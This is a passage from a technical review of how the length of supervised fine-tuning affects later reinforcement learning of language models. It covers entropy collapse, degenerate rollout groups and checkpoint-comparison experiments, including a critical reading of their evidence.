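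The confident mistakes are the problem for RL. At the early checkpoint in the table, the right token has a probability of 0.2 even when the model prefers another, so there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight samples at that position contains it. At the late checkpoint, where the probability is 0.001, the chance is 0.8%. The late checkpoint is the better model if training ends there, but RL will rarely have a correct sample to reinforce where the model still makes mistakes.

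Results from Kopiczko and colleagues limit this argument. The share of problems that their model solved in at least one of several attempts also rose, from 40% after one epoch to 74% after 32. This is partly because models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished attempt can't succeed, however varied the attempts are. Longer SFT can therefore reduce the variety of tokens and still increase the number of problems for which RL samples a correct answer.

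### Supervised fine-tuning as a zero-temperature limit

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, give a theoretical account of where the narrowing leads. They start from a compromise. At each position, choose the distribution $q$ over next tokens that maximises

$$\beta\, q(y^*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $y^*$ is the example's token and $\beta$ is the weight on reproducing it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$, which is zero when $q$ equals the base model's distribution and grows as $q$ moves away from it. The best $q$ multiplies the base probability of the example's token by $e^\beta$ and then rescales everything to sum to 1. With $b$ for that base probability,

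$$q(y^*) = \frac{e^{\beta}\,b}{1+(e^{\beta}-1)\,b}, \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{1+(e^{\beta}-1)\,b} \quad \text{for } y \neq y^*$$

In the four-token example, $b$ is 0.2. At $\beta = 2$, the training example's token rises to 0.65 and the others fall to 0.18, 0.13 and 0.04, keeping their original 4:3:1 proportions. The token's probability reaches 0.97 at $\beta = 5$ and approaches 1, the target of standard SFT, as $\beta$ grows without limit. In the physics behind the formula, $\beta$ is the inverse of temperature, so Zhao and colleagues call standard SFT the zero-temperature limit. At that limit, the base model's relative probabilities for the other tokens no longer affect the target.

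A collapsed checkpoint can confine RL through the same divergence. When RL penalises drift from the checkpoint, it maximises the reward minus $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the best policy would split its probability equally between the example's token and one alternative. The divergence at that position is 0.51 nats if the checkpoint gives the alternative a probability of 0.1, and 6.2 nats if it gives the alternative a probability of one in a million. The divergence goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero.

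The derivation shows which direction SFT pushes the model, but not how far a given checkpoint has moved. No finite amount of training reaches the limit, and the formula depends on $\beta$ rather than the number of epochs. Many RL runs also have no drift penalty. In those runs, the obstacle is that the policy almost never samples the alternative.

Zhao and colleagues built a training method on this account, with $\beta$ at 20 for one model and 10 for another. These values are so high that the softened target hardly differs from the standard one for ordinary tokens. If the base model gave the example's token a probability of $b = 0.2$, the target for that token at $\beta = 10$ is 0.9998. The target falls to about one half only when $b$ is about one in 22,000 at $\beta = 10$, or one in 485 million at $\beta = 20$. Better results from this method are therefore weak evidence that RL benefits from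 keeping ordinary alternatives such as "tea".

### From confident tokens to identical rollouts

Most tokens in a solution follow almost automatically from the text before them. The variety comes from a smaller number of decision points, such as which method to try or whether to check a result. Suppose a group has eight rollouts and each solution has 20 decision points. At each point, the model makes its top choice with the same probability, independently of the others.

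| Probability of the top choice | One rollout takes the top path throughout | All eight do | At least one of eight tries an alternative at a given point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 1 in 21 million | 57% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 85% | 0.8% |

The second column is the top-choice probability to the power 20, and the third is that probability to the power 160. At 0.9, the eight rollouts in a group almost never all follow the top path, but at 0.99 they do so 20% of the time. Such a group is normally degenerate because all its rollouts make the same decisions. The last column matters most when the top path fails because of one wrong decision. A group then includes at least one rollout that tries the alternative 57% of the time at 0.9, but only 8% at 0.99.

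Low entropy also limits the update when the rewards do differ. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the policy's entropy bounds the size of its gradient. At a single position, the squared length of the log-probability gradient with respect to the logits, averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$. This is never larger than the entropy, because $1-p$ never exceeds $-\log p$. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared length is 0.18. For probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02. Sampling a rare token still produces a large update, but this seldom happens.

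Average pass@1 can hide all of this. The next table compares three checkpoints that each solve 30% of attempts, again with groups of eight:

| Success rates | pass@1 | Degenerate groups | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every prompt | 0.30 | 6% | 0.94 |
| 0.9 on a quarter of prompts, 0.1 on the rest | 0.30 | 43% | 0.68 |
| Always right on 30% of prompts, always wrong on the rest | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |

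Narrowing moves a model down this table, towards being always right or always wrong on each prompt. Average pass@1 rises as the model narrows if the answers it settles on are right more often than its earlier attempts were. Average pass@1 therefore can't show whether the model still explores.

Zhao and colleagues found a smaller contrast of this kind in real models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with standard SFT and, separately, with their own version of SFT, and compared the results before RL. On four mathematics benchmarks, standard SFT had a slightly higher pass@1 (46.6% against 46.1%) but a lower pass@8 (58.0% against 63.2%). With a second base model, the two methods scored about the same on both measures.

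Aphale and Liu's checkpoints were much less collapsed than the bottom row. As SFT went from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, pass@1 rose from 0.151 to 0.187 and entropy fell by almost half, but pass@64 stayed between 0.897 and 0.932, so even the most heavily trained checkpoint could solve most problems at least once in 64 attempts. It still did badly in RL. Aphale and Liu propose that this happens through a cycle in which low entropy makes the rollouts alike, their rewards stop differing, the updates shrink to almost nothing, and the model deteriorates further. Between steps 10 and 400 of GRPO, the lowest entropy among five monitored problems fell by 37% for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint, from 0.078 to 0.049 nats, and by 78% for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, from 0.018 to 0.004 nats.

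So RL widened the difference that SFT had created. The cycle explains the fall in success rate less convincingly. If rollouts are merely alike, they should still succeed on some problems and fail on others, which would keep the average success rate near where it started, and a group with equal rewards doesn't push the model in a bad direction. Aphale and Liu attribute the further decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, but both also applied to the checkpoints that did well.

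### Entropy and reward during reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that RL uses up entropy comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They ran RL on 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with mathematics and programming problems and no measures to protect entropy. In every run, the entropy $H$ dropped quickly towards zero while the validation score $R$ rose and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. One curve described the relation:

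$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, the score would be 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 and 48% at 0.1. Its maximum would be $b-a$, or 50%, at zero entropy.

These two coefficients were enough to fit more than 200 measurements, and changing the RL algorithm did not alter the curve. For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

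One explanation for the steady fall in entropy is that RL mostly reinforced successful attempts that were already likely throughout these training runs. Making likely successes more likely concentrates the policy, whereas reinforcing rare ones spreads it out.

Cui and colleagues started their main runs from base models and did not compare checkpoints from one SFT run, so their curve may not predict how such checkpoints differ. The gain still available at entropy $H$ is $a(e^H-1)$, so a model that starts at 0.1 nats has about half as much left to gain as one that starts at 0.2, if both have the same $a$. But more SFT may change $a$ and $b$ as well as $H$, and a checkpoint with less entropy could have a higher ceiling. Aphale and Liu cite this work as showing that a model's initial entropy determines its ceiling in RL, but the equation doesn't support that, because the ceiling $b-a$ does not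 contain the initial entropy.

Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, and later work has shown that a model can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its level before RL. The model's score on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed and whose score levelled off early. This supports the worry that a collapsed policy stops improving, but it doesn't refute the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted, because they fitted it under different conditions.

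The relation between entropy and performance also varies by task. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and found a rank correlation between entropy and average score of +0.42 on AIME 2024 but −0.89 on a programming benchmark, where lower entropy went with better results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites several studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved performance, and leaves open whether entropy has any causal effect on performance.

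A policy's entropy is a poor guide to how well it will perform. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) compared RL methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that ranking the methods by score did not match ranking them by entropy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of a set of 500 competition problems at the two sizes, respectively. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy, had the best average over five benchmarks at the smaller size. At the larger size, its score on the same 500 problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers ran into the length limit.

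### Useful variety and noise

Both nonsense and sound alternatives raise entropy, so a large increase can be less useful than a small one. Suppose a change to training shifts 1% of the probability at every token of a 400-token answer to tokens that make no sense there. This adds at least 22 nats of entropy over the answer, and only 2% of attempts avoid every bad token. Suppose instead that the model has one clear next token almost everywhere, but gives a sound alternative 10% probability at each of 20 decision points. This adds only 6.5 nats, yet a group of eight attempts almost always contains several different approaches, none of them nonsense.

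Wang and colleagues found that rewarding entropy during SFT does not reliably counter narrowing. The method subtracts $\alpha H$ from the loss at every token, where $H$ is entropy and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus. When $\alpha$ was too small, entropy barely rose. At 0.08 and above, some distributions became almost uniform and training became unstable. An intermediate value of 0.06 increased entropy but did not improve pass@32. In their main comparison, the bonus raised entropy from 0.31 to 0.36, while the average score changed from 48.5 to 48.1 in mathematics and from 51.3 to 50.4 on tests of other knowledge. These score differences show no benefit, though they are too small to establish harm.

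An entropy bonus applied to every token pushes the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. This adds randomness to names and numbers, which need to stay fixed, as well as to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark places where the reasoning can take another direction. When Wang and colleagues applied the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the score on the other tests rose to 52.3. Label smoothing, which gives every token in the vocabulary a small share of the target probability, is similarly indiscriminate, and it did not fix Aphale and Liu's collapsed checkpoint.

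Some loss of entropy is an improvement. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that, as entropy fell early in RL, the model produced fewer answers that were in the wrong format or mixed languages, and less garbled or repetitive text. SFT on clean examples can remove the same faults, which lowers entropy without losing any useful approaches. The model with the highest entropy is also not necessarily the best. Of the SFT variants that Wang and colleagues compared, the one with the highest entropy, 0.66, averaged 49.3 in mathematics, while their own method reached 51.0 with an entropy of 0.43.

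## Experiments in which an early or middle checkpoint worked best

Running the same RL from several checkpoints of one SFT run and comparing the results directly tests whether narrowing harms RL. In several such experiments, RL worked better from an early or middle checkpoint than from the last one. Aphale and Liu published the most detailed of these experiments in June 2026.

### Five checkpoints of a code-writing model

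Aphale and Liu's main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open base model for programming. The 5,000 SFT solutions came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each consisted of brief reasoning followed by code. Aphale and Liu ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, taken at 1.0, 1.9, 2.9, 3.8 and 5.8 epochs. Each group had eight rollouts, and a program earned a reward only if it passed all its unit tests. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

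RL used 1,096 problems that were not in the SFT data. To choose them, Aphale and Liu sampled 16 attempts at each candidate problem from the 2.9-epoch checkpoint and kept the problems with 1 to 14 successes. This selection could have favoured checkpoints in the middle of the range, but the results did not peak at 2.9 epochs.

Every 50 steps, they tested the model on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, with 20 attempts at each. The highest pass@10 in these tests is listed as the peak in the table below. They also ran a larger evaluation, with 128 attempts per problem, before and after RL. They repeated the procedure with the second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, at four of the five depths. All figures are averages over the three seeds.

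| Model and SFT epochs | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 before RL (larger evaluation) | pass@10 after RL (larger evaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |
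| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

For Qwen, the peak during RL fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as SFT went on, even though pass@1 before RL rose. The drop of 0.325, equivalent to 13 of the 40 problems, is far larger than the variation between seeds, which spanned less than 0.1 at both the first and the last checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before RL was the worst starting point for RL in every seed.

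The two extremes also behaved differently over time. In one seed, pass@10 for the 1.0-epoch run rose from 0.748 at step 50 to 0.824 at step 250, then stayed within 5% of that level. The 5.8-epoch run peaked at 0.527 at step 50, the first test, then fell to 0.176 by step 200 and recovered only to 0.331 by step 400.

DeepSeek-Coder did not show this inversion. Its peaks all lie between 0.861 and 0.891, and the 1.0-epoch checkpoint has the lowest. In the larger evaluation, RL improved every checkpoint slightly, and the order of the four by pass@10 was the same before and after RL. The usual rule would have done almost no harm, because the two checkpoints with the highest pass@1 finished at 0.870 and 0.875, compared with 0.884 for the best.

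Aphale and Liu explain the contrast by comparing each model's success rate with 0.083, the rate at which half of all groups of eight are degenerate. DeepSeek-Coder started at more than four times this threshold, so RL always had enough groups with both successes and failures. Qwen started at about twice the threshold, and its most heavily trained checkpoint fell below it during RL. This explanation fits the results, but the models also differ in size and pre-training, and two models are too few to tell which difference matters. DeepSeek-Coder also narrowed less during SFT. Its entropy stayed well above Qwen's lowest value even when Aphale and Liu extended its SFT to 9.6 epochs, without running RL.

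### How large the effect is

Qwen's inversion was much smaller in the larger evaluation. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint was now the best after RL, with a pass@10 of 0.643, compared with 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. The difference of 0.090 is between three and four problems out of 40. The 1.0-epoch checkpoint's lead over the 5.8-epoch one fell from 0.325 in the tests during training to 0.044.

The 1.0-epoch checkpoint had a pass@10 of 0.663 before RL. With RL, it rose to 0.806 in the tests during training but fell to 0.597 in the larger evaluation, so the two results differ on whether RL helped. The number of attempts cannot explain the difference, because the pass@k estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. Comparing a peak with an end point does not explain it either, because the 1.0-epoch run described above stayed close to its peak until the end. For the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, the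 larger evaluation gave the higher score after RL, 0.553 compared with a peak of 0.481 in the tests during training. For DeepSeek-Coder, the two evaluations agree to within about 0.02.

Aphale and Liu do not explain the difference. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, because the 3.8- and 5.8-epoch checkpoints come last in both evaluations. The size of the effect is uncertain, since choosing 5.8 epochs over 1.0 could lower pass@10 by anything from 0.04 to 0.33.

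In the larger evaluation, pass@10 also fell after RL from every Qwen checkpoint, by between 0.017 and 0.148. The highest Qwen pass@10, 0.700, came from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint before any RL, so the longest SFT without RL was the best choice for getting at least one correct program in ten attempts. RL can still be useful, because it can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@10. In the tests during training, pass@1 for the 1.0-epoch run was between 0.276 and 0.335, about twice its starting value.

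### Two failed rescues

Aphale and Liu tried two ways of repairing the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, each in a single seed.

| SFT epochs and change | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, no change | 0.137 | 0.824 |
| 1.0, drift penalty | 0.137 | 0.684 |
| 5.8, no change | 0.187 | 0.527 |
| 5.8, drift penalty | 0.187 | 0.461 |
| 5.8, label smoothing | 0.600 | 0.214 |

Aphale and Liu first tried switching on the drift penalty. At a strength of 0.01, it made both checkpoints worse and left their order unchanged. They did not tune the strength, and they say that the result rules out only this value. A much stronger penalty would at least have limited the damage by holding the policy near its starting checkpoint, which had a pass@10 of about 0.70 before RL, well above the 0.527 that the policy reached during RL. In their slides, they nevertheless conclude that the fix has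 to happen before RL, but they tested only one weak penalty with one seed, which is thin support for that conclusion.

The second attempt was label smoothing, which spread 10% of the target probability over the whole vocabulary. It more than tripled pass@1 before RL, to 0.600, but led to the worst RL result in the study. Pass@10 can never be lower than pass@1, so it was at least 0.600 before RL. By the first test, RL had reduced it to 0.214 or less.

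Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing adds the useless kind of entropy. This explains why the extra entropy didn't help, but in their derivation smoothing also lowers the probability of the correct token, and so the success rate, which actually went up. The smoothed targets also can't have taken full effect, because if one token in ten had been random, almost no program of a few hundred tokens would have run. The experiment shows that a high pass@1 does not guarantee a good start for RL, but it doesn't explain why this checkpoint was such a bad one.

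### Whether vanishing gradients explain the decline

Aphale and Liu blame the decline on similar rollouts and vanishing gradients, but their own measurements raise several difficulties for this account.

At the start of RL, the late checkpoint had more signal than the early one. Based on average success rates, Aphale and Liu's formula for the expected variance of rewards in a group gives 0.133 at 5.8 epochs and 0.112 at 1.0. An average success rate can hide differences between problems, but pass@10 also implies more signal at the late checkpoint, with no success in 30% of groups of ten at 5.8 epochs, compared with 34% at 1.0. Across the 15 Qwen runs, higher expected variance before RL was associated with a worse result (rank correlation −0.75). Aphale and Liu interpret this as a side effect of longer SFT, which raised the success rate but harmed the result in some other way. That may be right,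 but it means the shortage of signal developed during RL.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that degenerate groups caused the decline. Pass@1 for the 5.8-epoch run fell from 0.187 to 0.085 in the first 50 steps and reached 0.020 by step 200, so about 60% of the loss came while the success rate was still above the 0.083 threshold. Aphale and Liu calculate that only 19% of groups were degenerate when RL began. Degenerate groups don't change the policy, so something else must have started the decline. The partial recovery after step 200 is also hard to explain this way, since gradients should have been weakest then.

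The successes that remained at step 200 were scattered over many problems. Pass@10 was 0.176, almost nine times the pass@1 of 0.020. A narrow policy that always solved a few problems and never the rest would have had a pass@10 close to its pass@1. The highest pass@10 possible with an average of 0.020 is 0.183, which requires every problem to have the same 2% success rate. It seems more likely that nearly all attempts failed for some general reason, such as broken code or a faulty format, than that the model was committed to wrong answers, though the published figures cannot identify the reason.

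The evidence that rollouts were alike is also indirect. The entropy figures cover only the first token of answers that average about 400 tokens, and answers that start the same way can still vary widely afterwards. Aphale and Liu say elsewhere in the paper that attempts at the same problem usually diverge within 10 to 20 tokens, so most of each answer could differ. Comparing the rollouts in each group directly would have tested the claim better.

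First-token entropy also doesn't consistently predict the outcomes. In one seed, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy (0.192 nats) than the checkpoints at 1.9 and 2.9 epochs but did worse in RL than either. DeepSeek-Coder's 5.8-epoch checkpoint had an average entropy of 0.185, below the 0.227 of Qwen's first checkpoint, but still improved under RL.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that more SFT can make a checkpoint worse for RL, but weaker evidence that low entropy is the cause. Aphale and Liu say that rescuing a collapsed checkpoint would be stronger causal evidence. Their account lacks a process that pushes the policy in a harmful direction.

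### Collapse at both ends in a tool-using model

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* describes one candidate for such a process, in a much larger model and on a different task. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking already reasoned well in text, and the researchers wanted it to run Python code while working on competition mathematics. When they only gave it access to Python, it made almost no calls to the tool in 400 attempts, and its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 66% to 58%. They therefore used SFT to train it on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that mixes reasoning with short pieces of code.

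The student went through three phases. At first, it called the tool far more often but solved fewer problems, and more of its answers hit the length limit. One early checkpoint called a function by the wrong name, received an error, and repeated this cycle for more than 80 calls. As SFT continued, the calls became useful, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. Performance then levelled off or declined, which the developers attribute to the student picking up the teacher's incidental habits, such as the length of its answers.

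The developers then started RL from one checkpoint in each phase, at epochs 1, 8 and 16. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, but the run from epoch 8 did not. The failure at epoch 1 fits the earlier argument about too little SFT, though here the model also already used tools often and badly. The developers believe that RL that rewarded only the final answer amplified these habits.

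The failure at epoch 16 is harder to explain, because that checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the one at epoch 8. The developers found one marked difference between the two, a train-inference mismatch that was about five times as large at epoch 16.

This mismatch arises because RL usually uses two separate programs, a fast inference engine that generates the rollouts and a training engine that computes the updates. Both load the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but they do the arithmetic differently, so their results differ slightly. Algorithms such as GRPO use the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling to decide how much to change that probability. If the two programs' results differ, the ratio is wrong even before training has changed the weights, and the update is calculated for a policy that did not generate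 the rollouts.

The error matters most for unlikely tokens. If the inference engine gives a common token a probability of 0.91 and the training engine gives it 0.90, the ratio is 0.99, which is harmless. If the probabilities for a rare token are 0.0004 and 0.0001, the ratio is 0.25, and the algorithm acts as if training had already made the token four times less likely. Qwen3-30B-A3B can produce larger disagreements than most models because it is a mixture of experts. For each token, a router selects a few of the model's components, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active. If the router selects different components in the two engines, the probabilities can differ considerably.

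The developers suggest that by epoch 16, the student had partly overfitted to its teacher. Python's output also keeps inserting text that the model did not write. They think this combination makes the model more likely to produce tokens to which it assigns extremely low probabilities, where the two programs disagree most. Unlike a mere lack of gradient, such errors can send updates in the wrong direction, so they could make a working policy worse. Aphale and Liu did not report this mismatch, so it is unknown whether it contributed to the early losses in their experiment.

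The only evidence that mismatch caused the collapse at epoch 16 is a correlation across two checkpoints. A clean test would start RL from epoch 16 with and without a correction for the mismatch. The developers did find that RL settings affect stability. Training collapsed quickly when they made four updates from each batch of rollouts, because the later updates used text from an outdated policy. Training was stable with one update per batch, and it improved further when the training engine reused the router's choices from the inference engine, a technique called rollout routing replay. Whether a checkpoint is usable may therefore depend on the RL software and settings as well as on the SFT.

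The experiment compared only three checkpoints, so it shows that the best stopping point lies somewhere between epochs 1 and 16 but doesn't establish that it is epoch 8. The paper presents the comparison as training curves, which contrast collapse with steady training but don't give a precise difference in score. The developers also changed the number of SFT epochs by model, using 12 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools.

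### Smaller comparisons

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a similar test in a simulated app with a tree of screens, where clicking an icon leads to another screen. The task for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, was to get from one given screen to another. After one to five epochs of SFT, the model trained with GRPO on single clicks, with rewards for the right type of action, the right position, naming the right icon and following the format.

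The model with one epoch of SFT started RL with a lower reward than the others, learned faster, and levelled off at the highest reward. The developers conclude that early checkpoints retain more plasticity, meaning that further training can improve them more, but this describes the result without explaining it. For this comparison they report only training reward curves, not how much better the one-epoch model became at reaching its target screen. In their main experiments, which also used one epoch of SFT, RL raised the success rate on complete navigation tasks from 14.3% to 17.2%.

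The developers recommend a moderate amount of SFT, but the best checkpoint was the earliest one they tried, so an even earlier one might have done better. One epoch was also a lot of training here. The navigation model processed 60,864 examples in that epoch, about twice as many as Aphale and Liu's code-writing model processed in 5.8 epochs. However, the navigation model had seen each example only once, while the code-writing model had seen each nearly six times. The number of epochs that works in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many will work in another.

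*SignalReasoner* reports that RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than RL from an earlier one, but it gives no figure for the difference. Its developer fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,542 worked solutions, about half on wireless communication and the rest on general mathematics. The SFT run was very short, with a single reported epoch of roughly 98 updates. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684, then rose to 0.71.

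The report's explanation is that the final model had become too concentrated on the patterns of its examples, but it includes no entropy measurements to support this. The rise in validation loss was small. If the losses are averages per token, the typical probability of the next token fell from 0.50 to 0.49. Training loss had meanwhile reached 0.36. In a true single pass, every training example is new to the model when it appears, so the two losses should stay close if both sets contain the same kind of text. The gap suggests that either the run repeated some material or the validation examples were a different kind of text, and each would change what "too much SFT" means here.

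The table gives the full accuracy results on 800 test problems, with and without SFT from the intermediate checkpoint, for GRPO and two variants meant to make its updates more stable.

| RL algorithm | RL from the base model | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 34.4% |
| GSPO | 34.9% | 37.8% |
| GMPO | 34.6% | 39.1% |

Even the better SFT checkpoint brought no gain when GRPO followed it, though it added about 3 and 4.5 percentage points with the other two algorithms. A comparison of checkpoints under one RL algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

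In *SPEAR*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of SFT data instead of the number of passes. They divided the MATH training problems between the two stages, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on a stronger model's solutions to one share of the problems and running RL on the rest. They increased the SFT share in steps of 10 percentage points. Results were best at 30% and declined gradually beyond that. They suggest that too much SFT reduces the variety of the model's attempts.

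But every problem Li and colleagues moved to SFT was one fewer for RL. MATH has 7,500 training problems, so a 30% SFT share leaves 5,250 for RL, and a 90% share leaves 750. The model went through the RL problems once, so the amount of RL shrank in proportion. The decline after 30% could come entirely from having less RL. To separate the effect of more SFT from the effect of less RL, they would have had to keep the RL problems fixed while changing the SFT share.

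The differences were also small. The model scored 73.8% with RL alone and 70.2% with SFT alone. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 74% has a standard error of about two points, so neighbouring shares are hard to tell apart even after averaging three runs. The reward was also unusual because, besides rewarding correct answers, it gave partial credit for following the same sequence of mathematical steps as the stronger model. Wrong attempts in the same group could therefore receive different rewards, so RL with this reward should depend less on SFT to supply the first successes.

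### How general the pattern is

Other work supports the broad finding. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after identical RL, models from stronger SFT checkpoints can perform much worse than models from weaker ones, though it attributes this to a mismatch between the SFT data and the model's own attempts. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* finds that the checkpoint with the highest score often doesn't gain the most from RL, and that the harm can begin before ordinary overfitting does. It attributes the harm to the model drifting too far from the base model. Kang and colleagues, who trained hundreds of models, also found cases in which a better SFT score led to a worse final result.

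These papers all report that the highest-scoring checkpoint can be the wrong choice, but they give different causes, which would need different remedies. More varied sampling might help if the rollouts are too alike. If the cause is that two programs compute different probabilities for the same output, correcting the software might make a late checkpoint usable.

Training somewhat too long can also do little harm. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) examines whether RL can teach a model to combine skills that it learned separately during SFT. It compares RL runs started from checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 SFT steps. The first checkpoint, with a training loss of about 0.44, was too early, and the model generalised poorly after RL. By 2,000 steps the loss was 0.16, and the results after RL were much better, although the score before RL had risen only moderately. The best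 results came at around 3,000 steps, with a loss of about 0.05. If that loss is an average per token, the model typically gave the example's next token a probability of about 95%. A model that had fitted its examples this closely could still learn a great deal from RL, and the paper describes this ability as robust to longer SFT.

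## Experiments in which training to saturation worked best

In the largest study of when to switch from SFT to RL, Ding and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Aphale and Liu. They advise continuing SFT until the validation loss has practically stopped falling, which they call saturation, and only then starting RL. Their main runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, and up to 889,000 mathematics solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on 2,157 problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

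### Estimating the score after unlimited RL

How much RL adds to the SFT score depends on how long it runs. Ding and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the scores during RL and extend it to the level it would approach with unlimited computation. Leaving out a small offset that is zero in most of the fits, the curve is

$$P(x) = P_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{SFT}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

Here $x$ is the computation spent on RL and $A$ is the ceiling. The difference $A - P_{\text{SFT}}$ is how much RL can still improve the score, which the paper calls plasticity. RL achieves half of that gain when $x = C$, and $B$ sets how sharply the score rises around that point.

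For one checkpoint, $P_{\text{SFT}}$ is 77.3, $A$ is 84.0, $B$ is 1.6 and $C$ is 16 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). The curve then gives about 80.7 after 16 exaFLOPs of RL, 83.0 after 48 and 83.8 after 160.

To compare switching points across datasets, Ding and colleagues divide each SFT run into four phases according to its lowest validation loss:

- The model is still adapting until the loss first comes within 2% of the minimum.
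- The phase is stable while the loss stays within 2% of the minimum.
- Overfitting is mild once the loss has risen to between 2% and 10% above the minimum.
- Overfitting is severe at 10% or more above it.

With 889,000 examples the minimum loss was 0.37, so the stable phase covers losses up to about 0.377, and severe overfitting would start at 0.407. Ding and colleagues chose the two percentages by experiment. Developers can be sure of the phase only in hindsight, because they don't know the minimum until the loss has passed it.

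### Results with 889,000 examples

Ding and colleagues ran RL from twelve checkpoints of the largest SFT run. The table shows seven of them.

| Epochs of SFT | Score after SFT | Fitted room for RL | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.9 | 8.8 | 80.7 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| 4.0 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 6.0 | 77.7 | 5.4 | 83.1 |
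| 7.8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

Longer SFT left less room for RL to improve the model, as the early-stopping experiments would suggest. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model settling into the patterns of its examples and losing the capacity to explore. But between 0.2 and 4 epochs, the SFT score rose by 8.1 points, while the room for RL shrank by only 6.7. RL without any SFT had the most room, 25.3 points, but it started from a score of 46.7 and could not make up the difference.

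To show how much switching early lowers the ceiling, Ding and colleagues compare the 80.7 from their second checkpoint with the 84.0 reached in the stable phase. But their first checkpoint, with half as much SFT as the second, had a ceiling of 82.5, only 1.5 points below the best, after one-twentieth of the SFT computation. Averages are a safer guide than any single pair of checkpoints. The five checkpoints from the first epoch average 80.9 and the seven from two epochs onwards average 83.3, a difference of about 2.4 points in favour of longer SFT. Nearly all of that gain had arrived by the second epoch, after which the ceiling neither rose nor fell consistently.

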